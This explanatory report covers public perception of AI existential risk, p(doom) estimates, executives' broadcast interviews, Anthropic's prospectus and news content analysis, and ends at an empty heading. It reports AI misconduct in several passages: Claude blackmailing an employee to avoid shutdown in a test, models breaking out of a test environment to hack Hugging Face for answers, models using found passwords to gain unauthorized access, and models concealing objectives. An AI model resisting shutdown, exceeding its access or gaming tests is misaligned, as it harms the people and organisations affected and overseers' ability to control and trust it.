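# Public understanding of AI risk and the role of broadcast media

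## What the warnings say and how they reach the public

Since 2023, some of the people who build artificial intelligence (AI) have warned of existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Most of them are warning about superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. They include the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build some of the most capable AI models, and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped create the neural networks behind those models. Journalists often call Hinton the "godfather of AI". Most people encounter the warnings second-hand, on television, in the news or in clips on their phones. Most research on whether people hear the warnings, believe them and want anything done about them comes from the United States.

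### What people fear

*AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, a September 2026 Axios explainer, sorts the fears grouped under "doom" roughly by who or what does the harm. One category is misuse, in which someone uses AI to design a biological weapon that would once have needed a team of specialists, or to cripple a power grid with a cyberattack.

Loss of control means harm done by AI systems that act against the intentions of the people running them. Such a system might deceive its overseers, copy itself or resist being shut down, even if nobody built it to be hostile. Hinton's explanation is that AI systems pursue whatever goal people give them and may derive subgoals along the way, including getting rid of people (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). A system can't finish its task if somebody switches it off, so almost any task gives it some reason to prevent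 that. Researchers use the word misalignment when a system's goals or behavior diverge from what its developers intended. The divergence may not show until the system has more autonomy or ability (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

An incident in July 2026 closely fits Hinton's argument, though on a small scale. OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Hugging Face contained the intrusion on its own.

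The remaining fear is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over designing and training their successors, and each generation builds the next one faster than humans could. This makes loss of control harder to prevent, because people have less time to notice a misaligned system and fix it. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's alignment work and joined its board in September 2026, expects humanity to lose control of superintelligence permanently if companies build it without better alignment methods, and thinks "most people could die" as a result, according to Axios.

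These differences matter when interpreting opinion polls, because someone who tells a pollster that AI is dangerous may be thinking of a hacker using it and may never have considered an AI system that nobody controls.

### What a p(doom) figure means

A p(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI leads to catastrophe, often human extinction. Hinton's is probably the best known. On CBS in April 2025, he gave a 10 to 20% chance that AI systems "take over", but called the figure a "wild guess" (Nolan, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*). He was more confident that the probability is very likely above 1% and below 99%, and said nearly all experts would agree. At a public event that September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he hated the term p(doom), then put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25% and "really, really well"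 at 75%, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025).

Neither man's estimate rests on measurement, because there are no past superintelligences to count the way an insurer counts house fires. The numbers reflect how strongly a person believes something, and Hinton's have varied. In an earlier interview, transcribed in *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*, he placed the chance of AI wiping out humanity somewhere between "naught percent and 100 percent", laughed, and settled on "not inconceivable". In 2024 he said he actually thought the risk was more than 50%, but offered 10 to 20%, his best-known figure, to make room for the opinions of people he knew. According to *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, he told the BBC's *Newsnight* in September 2026 that 10% did not seem unreasonable, that 1% would be silly and that nobody knows how to make the estimate.

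Reports also attach the same number to different events. Hinton gave CBS a 10 to 20% chance of an AI takeover. Fortune (2026) reported the same figure as his chance of human extinction within 30 years, and Scribner (2026), in *Enough predictions*, as his chance of societal collapse. A takeover could leave most people alive, and a society could collapse without any superintelligence. Similarly, Amodei's phrase "really, really badly" covers much more than extinction. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported his p(doom) as 10 to 25% and, a sentence later, said the makers of AI give as much as a 1-in-5 chance that it "wipes away our species".

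Christiano was more careful than most. In 2023 he gave two numbers, one more than twice the other because he was answering different questions. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* includes both numbers. It is published on If Anyone Builds It, the companion site of a book that argues against building superintelligence. Everyone on the site's list signed a public warning, so the list leans toward worried people.

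| Person | Year | Estimate | Of what | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | 2025 | 10–20% | AI systems "take over" | Nolan |
| Dario Amodei | 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Axios |
| Elon Musk | by 2025 | up to 20% | AI destroys the world | Axios |
| Paul Christiano | 2023 | 20% | Most humans die within 10 years of AI that makes human labor obsolete | If Anyone Builds It |
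| Paul Christiano | 2023 | 46% | Humanity has irreversibly messed up its future in those 10 years | If Anyone Builds It |
| Yoshua Bengio | 2023 | about 20% | It "turns out catastrophic" | If Anyone Builds It |
| Victoria Krakovna | 2023 | about 20% | She herself dies from AI before 2100 | If Anyone Builds It |
| Dan Hendrycks | 2023 | over 80% | "p(doom)", not further defined | If Anyone Builds It |

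The book's website also carries an objection to quoting p(doom) at all. One person may have a high p(doom) because they think nobody can prevent the catastrophe, and another because they think people could prevent it but won't bother. The number alone doesn't show which of these a person believes. If an audience assumes the first, the warning could discourage the effort it was meant to prompt.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in September 2026 that Hinton's number is "not grounded on science" and that such predictions do harm, for instance by scaring young people away from college. He is right that the number lacks a scientific basis, and Hinton agrees. But that doesn't show the risk is small, because evidence too weak to support an estimate of 10% is also too weak to rule out the risk.

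The figures sound very different outside the laboratories. Axios observed that among AI researchers, a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. The public hears a literal 10% chance of disaster, which almost nobody would accept when boarding an aircraft. If the researcher means the number literally, the public has understood it correctly.

### The warnings from 2023 to July 2026

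Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. He told *The New York Times* at the time that he had thought general AI was decades away but no longer did. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, links the 10 to 20% estimate to his departure, but Hinton gave it later.

On 30 May 2023 (DW, *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*, 2023), the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the most quoted warning, its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. It states that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority", and puts that risk in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and hundreds of others signed it. The organisers wanted to make the worry easier to voice and to show how many experts shared it. The sentence includes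 no probability, date, mechanism or policy, which presumably helped people with very different views to sign. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, its director, Dan Hendrycks, named present harms such as misinformation alongside the risk of extinction, and pointed out that the public had not been thinking about pandemics before COVID-19 either.

According to CNN's media newsletter that week, news organizations mostly treated the statement as "just another headline", and some large outlets had no article about it on their homepages. This was one newsroom's impression, and nobody had counted the coverage.

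Some warnings have come from people leaving AI companies. In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, left after disputes over how much priority the company gave to safety. Jan Leike, who had co-led its work on controlling superintelligence, left too, and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His post got 6.1 million views, according to Lichtenberg. By June 2025 Axios had found at least ten people who had quit the biggest AI companies over grave concerns about the technology. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) previewed a 38-page essay that Amodei published in January 2026 about the "real danger" of superhuman AI. In February Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team with the words "the world is in peril", and his announcement got about a million views in two days.

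The companies then made a series of disclosures themselves, which Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) lists. In April, Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model had found security flaws that had gone unnoticed in common software for nearly two decades. In June, it became the first leading AI company to call for a globally coordinated way to pause development. The Hugging Face break-in became public on 21 July.

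A week later, on 28 July, employees of the leading companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatures on the first day, and the total passed 1,200 the next day. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed. The signatories asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down later, since no company or country wants to slow down alone, but they did not ask anyone to slow down now. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, passed on a rough estimate, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that the signatories made up about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's.

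In 2023 the signatories mentioned extinction but proposed nothing in particular. Their letter three years later makes a specific request but never mentions extinction. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned of AI catastrophe, complained that the signatories were "softpedaling". He argued that engineers who disagreed over whether a bridge had a small or a large chance of collapse would close it, and would not open their statement with the better commutes it might bring. thezvi thought the vagueness was deliberate, and acceptable in exchange for so many important names.

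In September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning much like the earlier ones, and this one reached a mass audience.

### Hearing, worrying and caring enough to act

Awareness, concern and priority are distinct. Awareness is having heard that somebody gave a warning, whether or not one believes it. Concern is saying, when asked, that the risk is worrying or likely. Priority is ranking the issue above others, for example when choosing how to vote.

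A bus driver in Ohio might see Hinton on breakfast television. A month later, a pollster asks her whether AI might threaten humanity, and she says yes, it worries her a lot. Asked which issue will decide her vote, she says grocery prices, and after that her son's rent. She is aware of AI risk and concerned about it, but gives it no priority. Her answers are consistent, since groceries are a problem every week and she may not see what a vote could do about superintelligence. But a survey with only the question about worry would count her among the alarmed.

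News coverage could influence her through agenda-setting or framing. Agenda-setting is the effect of coverage on which issues people think are important, as distinct from what they think about them. If three weeks of evening news about AI led her to name it to the pollster, that would be agenda-setting, even if her opinion of Hinton never changed. Framing means presenting an issue in a way that emphasizes some aspects and leaves out others. News outlets framed the July letter in several ways within days. Fortune's headline described workers asking for Washington's help, SiliconANGLE's described researchers calling for new tools, and Axios wrote of a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best for itself by not cooperating, but all end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

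Repetition may also make the warnings more convincing. Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein use the term "availability cascade" for a process in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep repeating it. Lichtenberg notes that this can happen to a true claim as easily as to a false one, so a warning's popularity is not evidence for or against it.

### Two experiences of the same technology

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column of September 2026 contrasted two people's experiences of AI. A mid-career manager uses it as a search engine and to polish emails, finds it sometimes delightful and sometimes unimpressive, and doesn't understand the hype. A data scientist at Anthropic watches the models improve all day, then spends nights and weekends with people who do the same, discussing whether AI will cure cancer or destroy humankind. In the column's account, most people find AI modestly useful,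 while many of the people building it fear it.

The two are sketches, not survey respondents, but they suggest two possible explanations for insiders' fear. Insiders work with new models weeks before the public sees them and have early data on later ones months ahead, which is a reason to take their fear seriously. They also spend their free time with people who share it, which is a reason for some suspicion. The manager has no easy way to tell which matters more. A warning from an AI company also raises the question of why people who believe it are racing to build the technology. Axios expected critics to see such warnings as either hypocrisy or marketing based on fear.

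### What the evidence can show

A transcript shows what Amodei or Hinton said on air. In content analysis, researchers systematically code many news items by topic, source, tone or frame, which can replace an impression like CNN's with a count. Neither shows whether the audience was paying attention, because both cover only what newsrooms put out.

Surveys ask viewers directly, but they only record what people say at one moment in reply to one wording, and they are poor at explaining why. If concern rises in the month after a big interview, the cause may be the interview or electricity bills near a new data center. In experiments, researchers show a warning to a randomly chosen group and compare its answers with those of people who saw something else. A clear difference can then be attributed to the warning. But participants watch because a researcher asked them to, and often answer minutes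 later, so a real effect in the experiment may be gone within days.

Unlike those experiments, studies of television about other dangers can observe people watching at home, free to change the channel, but the findings may not apply to AI. The Coxon resignation brought a real warning about AI to an enormous audience. But it came weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, in a country already angry about data centers, so it is very hard to say how much of the reaction was due to the warning itself.

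## What AI company leaders have said in broadcast interviews

On 16 November 2025, Anderson Cooper interviewed Dario Amodei on *60 Minutes*, a CBS newsmagazine that regularly makes the top ten in the American television ratings. Many viewers had probably never read Amodei's essays and never would. Cooper asked some hard questions, but existential risk barely came up.

Like most television interviews, this one was edited. Earlier that month, *60 Minutes* aired 28 minutes of a 73-minute interview with Donald Trump, according to Fortune (2025), which compared the broadcast with the full recording CBS posted online. If a question is missing from a segment, the interviewer may well have asked it and an editor may have cut it.

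### Cooper's segment on Anthropic

CBS built the segment around an apparent contradiction. In a trailer titled *Anthropic*, CBS News introduced a $183 billion company that had "centered its brand around AI safety and transparency". It titled the segment *Why Anthropic's CEO spends so much time warning of AI's potential dangers* and described Amodei as warning about AI "while also racing against competitors" to develop it. This framing focuses on Amodei's seemingly contradictory behavior and leaves the question of whether people could lose control of AI mostly in the background.

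The network's written version, CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, takes the topics in this order:

1. Congress has passed no law that makes AI companies test for safety, so they police themselves.
2. Amodei lists his worries: the economy, misuse and "losing control of the model".
3. AI could eliminate a large share of office jobs.
4. A few people are making the decisions, and critics call Amodei an alarmist.
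5. Amodei and six colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic.
6. Anthropic tests Claude, its AI model, for dangerous abilities and odd behavior.
7. Hackers and criminals have already misused Claude.
8. Businesses are buying it anyway, and AI might cure most cancers.

The written version ends on medical progress, but the broadcast may have ended on the question of who is in charge. Video Highlight's automated summary of the broadcast, *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, finishes with unaccountable decision-makers and the need for regulation.

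Only the claim about jobs included both a number and a time frame. CBS reported that Amodei believes AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push up unemployment within five years. In the milder words CBS quoted, he said that without intervention, it's "hard to imagine that there won't be some significant job impact". Video Highlight's *Artificial Intelligence in 2025*, an automated summary of a *60 Minutes* compilation, gives the period as one to five years and reports that he named consulting, law and finance as vulnerable.

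The claims about misuse had the best evidence because some misuse had already happened. A week earlier, Anthropic had reported that hackers it believed China was backing had used Claude to spy on foreign governments and companies. In August it had disclosed schemes by criminals and by North Korea. Amodei said the company detected these operations and shut them down. Logan Graham, who runs the team that tests each new Claude for dangerous abilities, told Cooper that the capabilities a model would use to help make a biological weapon are usually the same ones that would help make vaccines. This is a harder problem because a company can't simply delete one ability and keep the other.

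Two examples illustrated the risk of losing control of AI. In Graham's hypothetical example, an AI capable of building a business might one day lock the owners out of it. The other example was an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers gave Claude control of an email account at an invented company, SummitBridge. Claude could learn from the emails that it was about to be shut down and that Kyle, the only employee who could prevent this, was having an affair. Claude wrote to Kyle, giving him five minutes to cancel the shutdown or it would send evidence of the affair to the whole board. Almost all the popular models from other companies that Anthropic tested also resorted to blackmail. Anthropic then made changes, and Claude no longer resorted to blackmail when the company repeated the test.

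This example is vivid, but it doesn't show how AI could pose an existential risk. Viewers heard about a product that misbehaved in a fictional office until its manufacturer fixed it. CBS's account doesn't explain why a more capable system might behave this way outside a test or why the fix might not hold, and readers would need both explanations to connect the example to a permanent loss of human control. CBS also says that Claude has no thoughts or feelings, and then that researchers identified patterns of activity inside it as panic. Both statements can be true if "panic" is just the researchers' label for a pattern, but CBS leaves readers to work that out.

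Cooper's toughest questions were about Amodei himself. *'I'm deeply uncomfortable'* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes an exchange in which Amodei said he was "deeply uncomfortable with these decisions being made by a few companies", and that this was one reason he had always advocated "responsible and thoughtful regulation". Cooper asked who had elected him and Sam Altman. "No one. Honestly, no one," Amodei replied. When Cooper left the programme, 60 Minutes included the question about who had elected them in his farewell reel, right after "Why should people trust you?"

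Amodei's admission that nobody elected him was disarming but easy to make, since it didn't oblige him to give anything up. The obvious follow-up question was which law he wanted. He had at least part of an answer, because in June 2025 he had criticized in *The New York Times* a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Neither CBS's nor Rogelberg's account of the interview includes a specific law.

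Cooper also asked Amodei about the charge of "safety theater", meaning a show of caution to help the brand. Amodei answered that some of what Anthropic says "just can be verified now", that the rest depends on the future, and that "we're calling it as best we can". That answer is fair but limited. Outsiders can rerun a blackmail test, but they can't yet check a forecast about superintelligence, and the forecasts are what people find frightening.

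CBS's account doesn't mention extinction or give a p(doom), although Amodei had publicly put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25% two months earlier. He called AI "an experiment" and said Anthropic was trying to put "bumpers or guardrails" on it, but the account doesn't say what result would make him stop. Coxon, the researcher who resigned in September 2026, complained that executives "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). The segment is consistent with his complaint, but it is equally consistent with an editor finding blackmail easier to show than extinction.

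### Other interviews since 2023

In April 2023, Scott Pelley of *60 Minutes* interviewed Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, who said the harm AI could do if deployed wrongly kept him up at night. When Pichai acknowledged that nobody fully understood how the models worked, Pelley asked why Google had turned one loose on society. That October, Pelley interviewed Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google by then. Hinton said AI might take over from humanity and that he couldn't see a path that guaranteed safety.

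Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was much more optimistic in April 2025, when he told Pelley that AI might help end all disease within about a decade. He also named misuse and loss of control as his two worries. When Pelley asked whether competition between companies was a race to the bottom on safety, Hassabis agreed that it might tempt some of them to cut corners.

Altman's early television warnings were mostly about misuse. In March 2023 he told ABC News that people should be happy his company was a little scared of its own technology, and he named disinformation and cyberattacks as the dangers. By September 2026 he was warning about loss of control, telling the United Nations Security Council that AI systems could "make decisions that people no longer understand or control" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

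In June 2026, Amodei gave the most precise warning of any of these leaders, but a casual viewer could easily have missed it. Emily Chang interviewed him for *The Circuit*, and Bloomberg released a 47-minute episode, *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut* (2026), followed a week later by a 70-minute version, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). More than an hour into the longer version, Chang asked whether he saw parallels between himself and Robert Oppenheimer, who led the building of the atomic bomb. Within a minute, Amodei put the chance of civilizational collapse at 10 to 25%, according to the transcript site CEOInterviews.AI, and argued that Anthropic lowers that chance more than it raises it. The site's list of figures from the shorter episode includes his jobs forecast and Anthropic's growth rate, but no probability of catastrophe.

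| Leader | Interview | Chance of catastrophe | Date given | What he asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sundar Pichai | *60 Minutes*, April 2023 | None | None | Laws and international treaties |
| Geoffrey Hinton (after leaving Google) | *60 Minutes*, October 2023 | None | AI may reason better than people in five years | Regulation, and a treaty banning military robots |
| Demis Hassabis | *60 Minutes*, April 2025 | None | AI as versatile as a human mind in five to ten years | Coordination between companies and between countries |
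| Dario Amodei | *60 Minutes*, November 2025 | None | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs could go within five years | "Responsible and thoughtful regulation" |
| Dario Amodei | *The Circuit*, June 2026 | 10–25% | Same share of jobs, one to five years | Checks and balances on companies and government |

The programmes in the table are all American, and their viewers rarely heard an estimate of the danger. Most of the dates concern what AI will be able to do or which jobs it will take, and none concerns when a catastrophe might happen.

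The interviewers pushed back mainly on whether the leaders were sincere or had any right to build this technology. Chang came closest to testing the risk itself. Amodei and Altman had appeared to refuse to hold hands for a photograph at a summit in India, and she asked how anyone could trust the people building this technology to cooperate on existential risk if they couldn't manage that. Amodei said the trustworthy companies should adopt good standards together, so that the untrustworthy ones look bad until they follow. He said he had known Hassabis for 15 years and that their companies swap safety ideas all the time. Reputational pressure could plausibly get a rival to publish more research, but it is less likely to work when holding back would mean losing the lead, or when a company doesn't mind looking bad. In the published conversation, Chang next asks about consumer apps rather than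 pressing him on this.

When Chang asked Amodei if his forecast for entry-level jobs was still 50%, he complained that his remarks "always get cut out of context to three seconds". He told her he had actually said that he didn't know what would happen and was giving an order of magnitude for how crazy things could get. He said people tend to clip the part where "doom is coming" and drop the part about what to do.

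This criticism is a bit unfair to CBS, which kept both Amodei's "could" and his "without intervention". Bloomberg's two versions of the same interview support it better. Chang asked how much traditional software AI would replace. In the long version, Amodei's answer starts with how hard this is to predict and includes the sentence "no one knows exactly what's going to happen". In the shorter episode, it starts with "the pie is getting bigger" and leaves out the caveat. CEOInterviews.AI then turned a possibility into a prediction about jobs without misquoting him. One of its takeaways from the shorter episode is that Amodei "still expects" AI to eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, while in the long version he says "I don't know exactly, but I'm still pretty concerned".

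### September 2026: "We need to slow down"

In June Amodei told Chang he was "not someone who believes we should shut this technology down". In September, days after Coxon resigned, he asked on CBS for something stronger than checks and balances. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI is a warning* reports that he called the speed of progress a "warning sign that we need to slow down". The network headed a clip with his admission that he hadn't appreciated how fast AI would progress. It headed the longer *Sunday Morning* interview, CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, with the harsher line that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks.

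That month he also gave a much shorter timeline, warning that within six to twelve months an AI system might be able to direct enough agents at once to seize control of the whole internet, according to the Associated Press reporter Ortutay (2026) in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. Unlike a p(doom), people will soon be able to check this forecast, which is about whether AI could seize control rather than whether it will.

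Less than a week after the *Sunday Morning* interview, the network featured Jensen Huang of Nvidia. CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* reports that he called it irresponsible to predict that AI will destroy humanity in a few years. On 27 September, CBS News put the question to AI experts in *Will artificial intelligence really kill us all?*. In about two weeks, a regular CBS viewer could hear that AI was moving dangerously fast, that this was a doomsday story, and then a discussion of which to believe. That's better than hearing only one view, but it also presents the matter as a quarrel between rich men, which is hard for viewers at home to judge.

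Castro notes that Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk also backed calls for greater caution in 2026. Huang rejects the warnings, and Yann LeCun did too while he was Meta's chief AI scientist. When a senator voiced alarm about the Chinese-backed hacking in November 2025, LeCun told him "You're being played" and accused the people issuing such warnings of wanting to regulate freely available models out of existence.

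### What Anthropic told investors

People rarely face consequences for loose statements on television, but a company selling shares in the United States has to describe the risks to investors and faces legal trouble if it misleads them. On 10 September 2026, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) asked how Anthropic's lawyers would word the risk of ending civilization. Their wording appeared on 26 October, when Anthropic filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

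ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes in full Anthropic's statement that concerns "have been raised both within our organization" and by outsiders that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic wrote that the danger arises if companies don't build and run such systems with appropriate safeguards, and particularly if somebody misuses them, turns them into weapons or lets them operate with a high degree of autonomy.

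On *The Circuit*, Amodei gave the warning as his own view and included a number. Anthropic's prospectus attributes the same worry to unnamed people who have raised concerns. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes the blog thezvi, complained that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that the company wants to claim a big mission while sounding as normal as possible. He thinks the company is "downplaying the danger quite a lot".

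Most reporters had the opposite reaction. Ortutay counted 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, against 38 pages for SpaceX. Madison Mills of Axios called them the wildest in the history of share offerings. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) put the section at 69,800 words, against 15,600 for Meta. But Quantinuum came second with 50,400, so we can't infer much about extinction from length alone. Many of Anthropic's pages concern ordinary risks, such as those involving computing contracts, key staff and electricity for data centers. Lawyers also have good reason to list any risk they can think of, since a company rarely gets into trouble for warning too much. The mention of existential risk in a prospectus is therefore weak evidence about how likely it is.

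The specific disclosures in Anthropic's prospectus are more informative, and some go well beyond what Cooper's audience heard. SummitBridge was invented, but Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed settings and opened an individual's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight.

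The company also warned that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, quotes the company as saying that its ability to measure its models' alignment "may decline as a result". A year after television viewers heard that Claude stopped blackmailing people once Anthropic made changes, investors learned that such a result might become harder to trust. Some of that difference must come from a year of progress in the models, so the difference alone doesn't show that Amodei was hiding something from Cooper.

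A company's risk section has to explain how each risk could hurt shareholders. Anthropic warned that AI might progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", which could adversely affect its business. It also warned that the whole insurance industry might not have enough capacity to pay after a catastrophic incident.

Amodei's spoken remarks about the conflict between safety and money agree with Anthropic's prospectus. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure". In the prospectus, the company concedes that its models' abilities may advance faster than its safety measures. His September plea for a slowdown is harder to reconcile with the business plan. As Mowshowitz reads the plan, Anthropic won't slow down on its own, and says it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve recursive self-improvement,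 with AI building better AI. Amodei's "we need to slow down" is consistent with this only if "we" means the whole industry, but a viewer could easily have taken it to mean Anthropic.

### Axios, Amodei and "free will"

A month after the filing, Amodei was in a public dispute over what his interviews meant. On 25 November 2026, Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that a common view inside Anthropic was that humanity should hand some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. She cited people familiar with internal discussions, who said some employees agreed on this. Part of the argument for this view is an analogy with self-driving cars, where it makes sense for people to drive less once statistics show that the car is the safer driver.

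Mills tied this view to Amodei with four of his own remarks. They are very different kinds of statement:

- In a February 2026 *New York Times* interview, he said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. This is a recommendation, about particular kinds of decision.
- On CBS the same month, he argued that democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deploy them first. This one is conditional. He was in a public fight with the Pentagon at the time, partly because Anthropic refused to let it use Claude for such weapons.
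- In November 2024 he said AI systems could come to lead scientific research, and "they'll be ordering humans" or other AI systems around. This is a prediction about laboratories.
- In a 2024 essay, he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. This is speculation about one future among several.

Mills included some evidence against her reading. She quoted Amodei as saying that people will often "want to stay in charge", even where AI would make better decisions. She also included Anthropic's reply that Amodei has often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

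The headline is stronger than the text below it. In the headline, AI leaders "clash over surrendering human free will". Mills's opening sentence is about surrendering only "some decision-making power", and in the next line critics warn of a slippery slope from there to forfeiting free will. Nothing she quotes from Amodei mentions free will.

He replied on X the same day that he did not believe people should "surrender human free will" to AI, and that it was "absurd" to suggest he did. According to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), he opposes letting AI govern, but thinks letting it drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software from start to finish is often clearly desirable because it will save lives. He said it may still make sense to slow or stop some uses of this second kind, such as AI developing more powerful AI with too little supervision.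 An Axios spokesperson told Castro that the outlet stood by its report.

The distinction is real and resolves the self-driving car example, but it doesn't resolve everything Mills quoted, because an AI that decides who gets what in an economy is much closer to governing than to driving. He denied the headline, but The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he did not address his earlier remarks on the topic.

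Amodei also accused unnamed rival executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", by which he meant repeating slogans about human control while building the same products as everyone else. Meta's Alexandr Wang had written that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Altman had called the idea of a gradual handover "terrible". Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed with Amodei about the slogans. Castro thought the leaders might agree more than their rhetoric suggested, since Altman's stated position resembles Amodei's. All of them also had commercial interests. Anthropic's shares had begun trading a week earlier and fell below their first-day price that Wednesday.

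Amodei defended himself by saying that nobody who had read his writing or interviews carefully could reasonably have reached Axios's conclusion. *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), a copy of the Axios follow-up on the Lebanese site Ya Libnan, repeated this defense to readers, most of whom had probably never done that reading. They had to rely on the headlines, which conflicted on 25 November. Axios had a page title about an "Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency to AI", and Newsweek had "Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI".

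## What news coverage of AI contains

Axios and Newsweek gave readers opposite impressions of Amodei on the same day, but two headlines can't show what the news usually contains, so researchers use content analysis. Large-scale content analyses of AI news are still fairly rare, according to *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), and nearly all of them cover newspapers and websites. In these studies, existential risk makes up a small part of the coverage, well behind jobs, fake content and privacy.

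### How a content analysis works

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, examined which dangers of AI the world's press writes about. They searched GDELT, a database that tracks online news, for 41 keywords and found links to more than 1.2 million English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024. They kept only national news outlets with a usable rating of political leaning, which left 163,314 links. Their software could download only about a quarter of those articles, because many were behind paywalls or had disappeared. The final sample of 42,853 articles from 27 countries leans toward news that people can read for free.

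Researchers then code each article. For one about Amodei's *60 Minutes* interview, they might label the topic as AI safety, the source as a company executive and the frame as hypocrisy.

People can disagree about labels like these, so researchers usually have at least two coders label the same items independently and then compare. A simple percentage of agreement is misleading when a category is rare. Suppose two coders each mark 5% of articles as being about extinction, entirely at random. They'll still agree on about 90% of the articles, because both will nearly always write "no". A common measure called Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

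alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 short descriptions of harm from the articles and reached an alpha of 0.97, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

They then had a language model, GPT-4o, sort the rest, and it was much less reliable. Of the 1,060 items people had already coded, it put about 15% in a plainly wrong category. The researchers therefore reported only the six categories in which the model had found at least 70% of the cases the human coders found. The resulting percentages are good enough to tell a major topic from a minor one, but differences of a point or two don't mean much.

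### Thirty years of The New York Times

Newspapers wrote about losing control of AI long before ChatGPT. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) searched more than 3 million *New York Times* articles published since 1986 and found about 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. Three paid online workers labeled each paragraph. AI coverage reached its lowest point in 1995 and rose sharply from 2009. Over the whole period, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one.

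The share of AI articles that raised the fear of losing control more than tripled between the 1980s and the 2010s, but there were only 231 mentions of it in thirty years, or fewer than eight a year. Even that number may be too high, because Fast and Horvitz counted a concern as present if just one of the three workers labeling a paragraph saw it. When they checked this rule on another concern, military uses of AI, about one in five of the flagged paragraphs did not express it. Requiring two votes would have removed these false positives but missed 41% of the real cases.

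Fast and Horvitz used the newspaper's coverage as a stand-in for public opinion, but it is a weak one. An article about a meeting of worried computer scientists is evidence that the scientists are worried, and perhaps that an editor found this newsworthy, but not that the public is worried too.

### Who gets quoted

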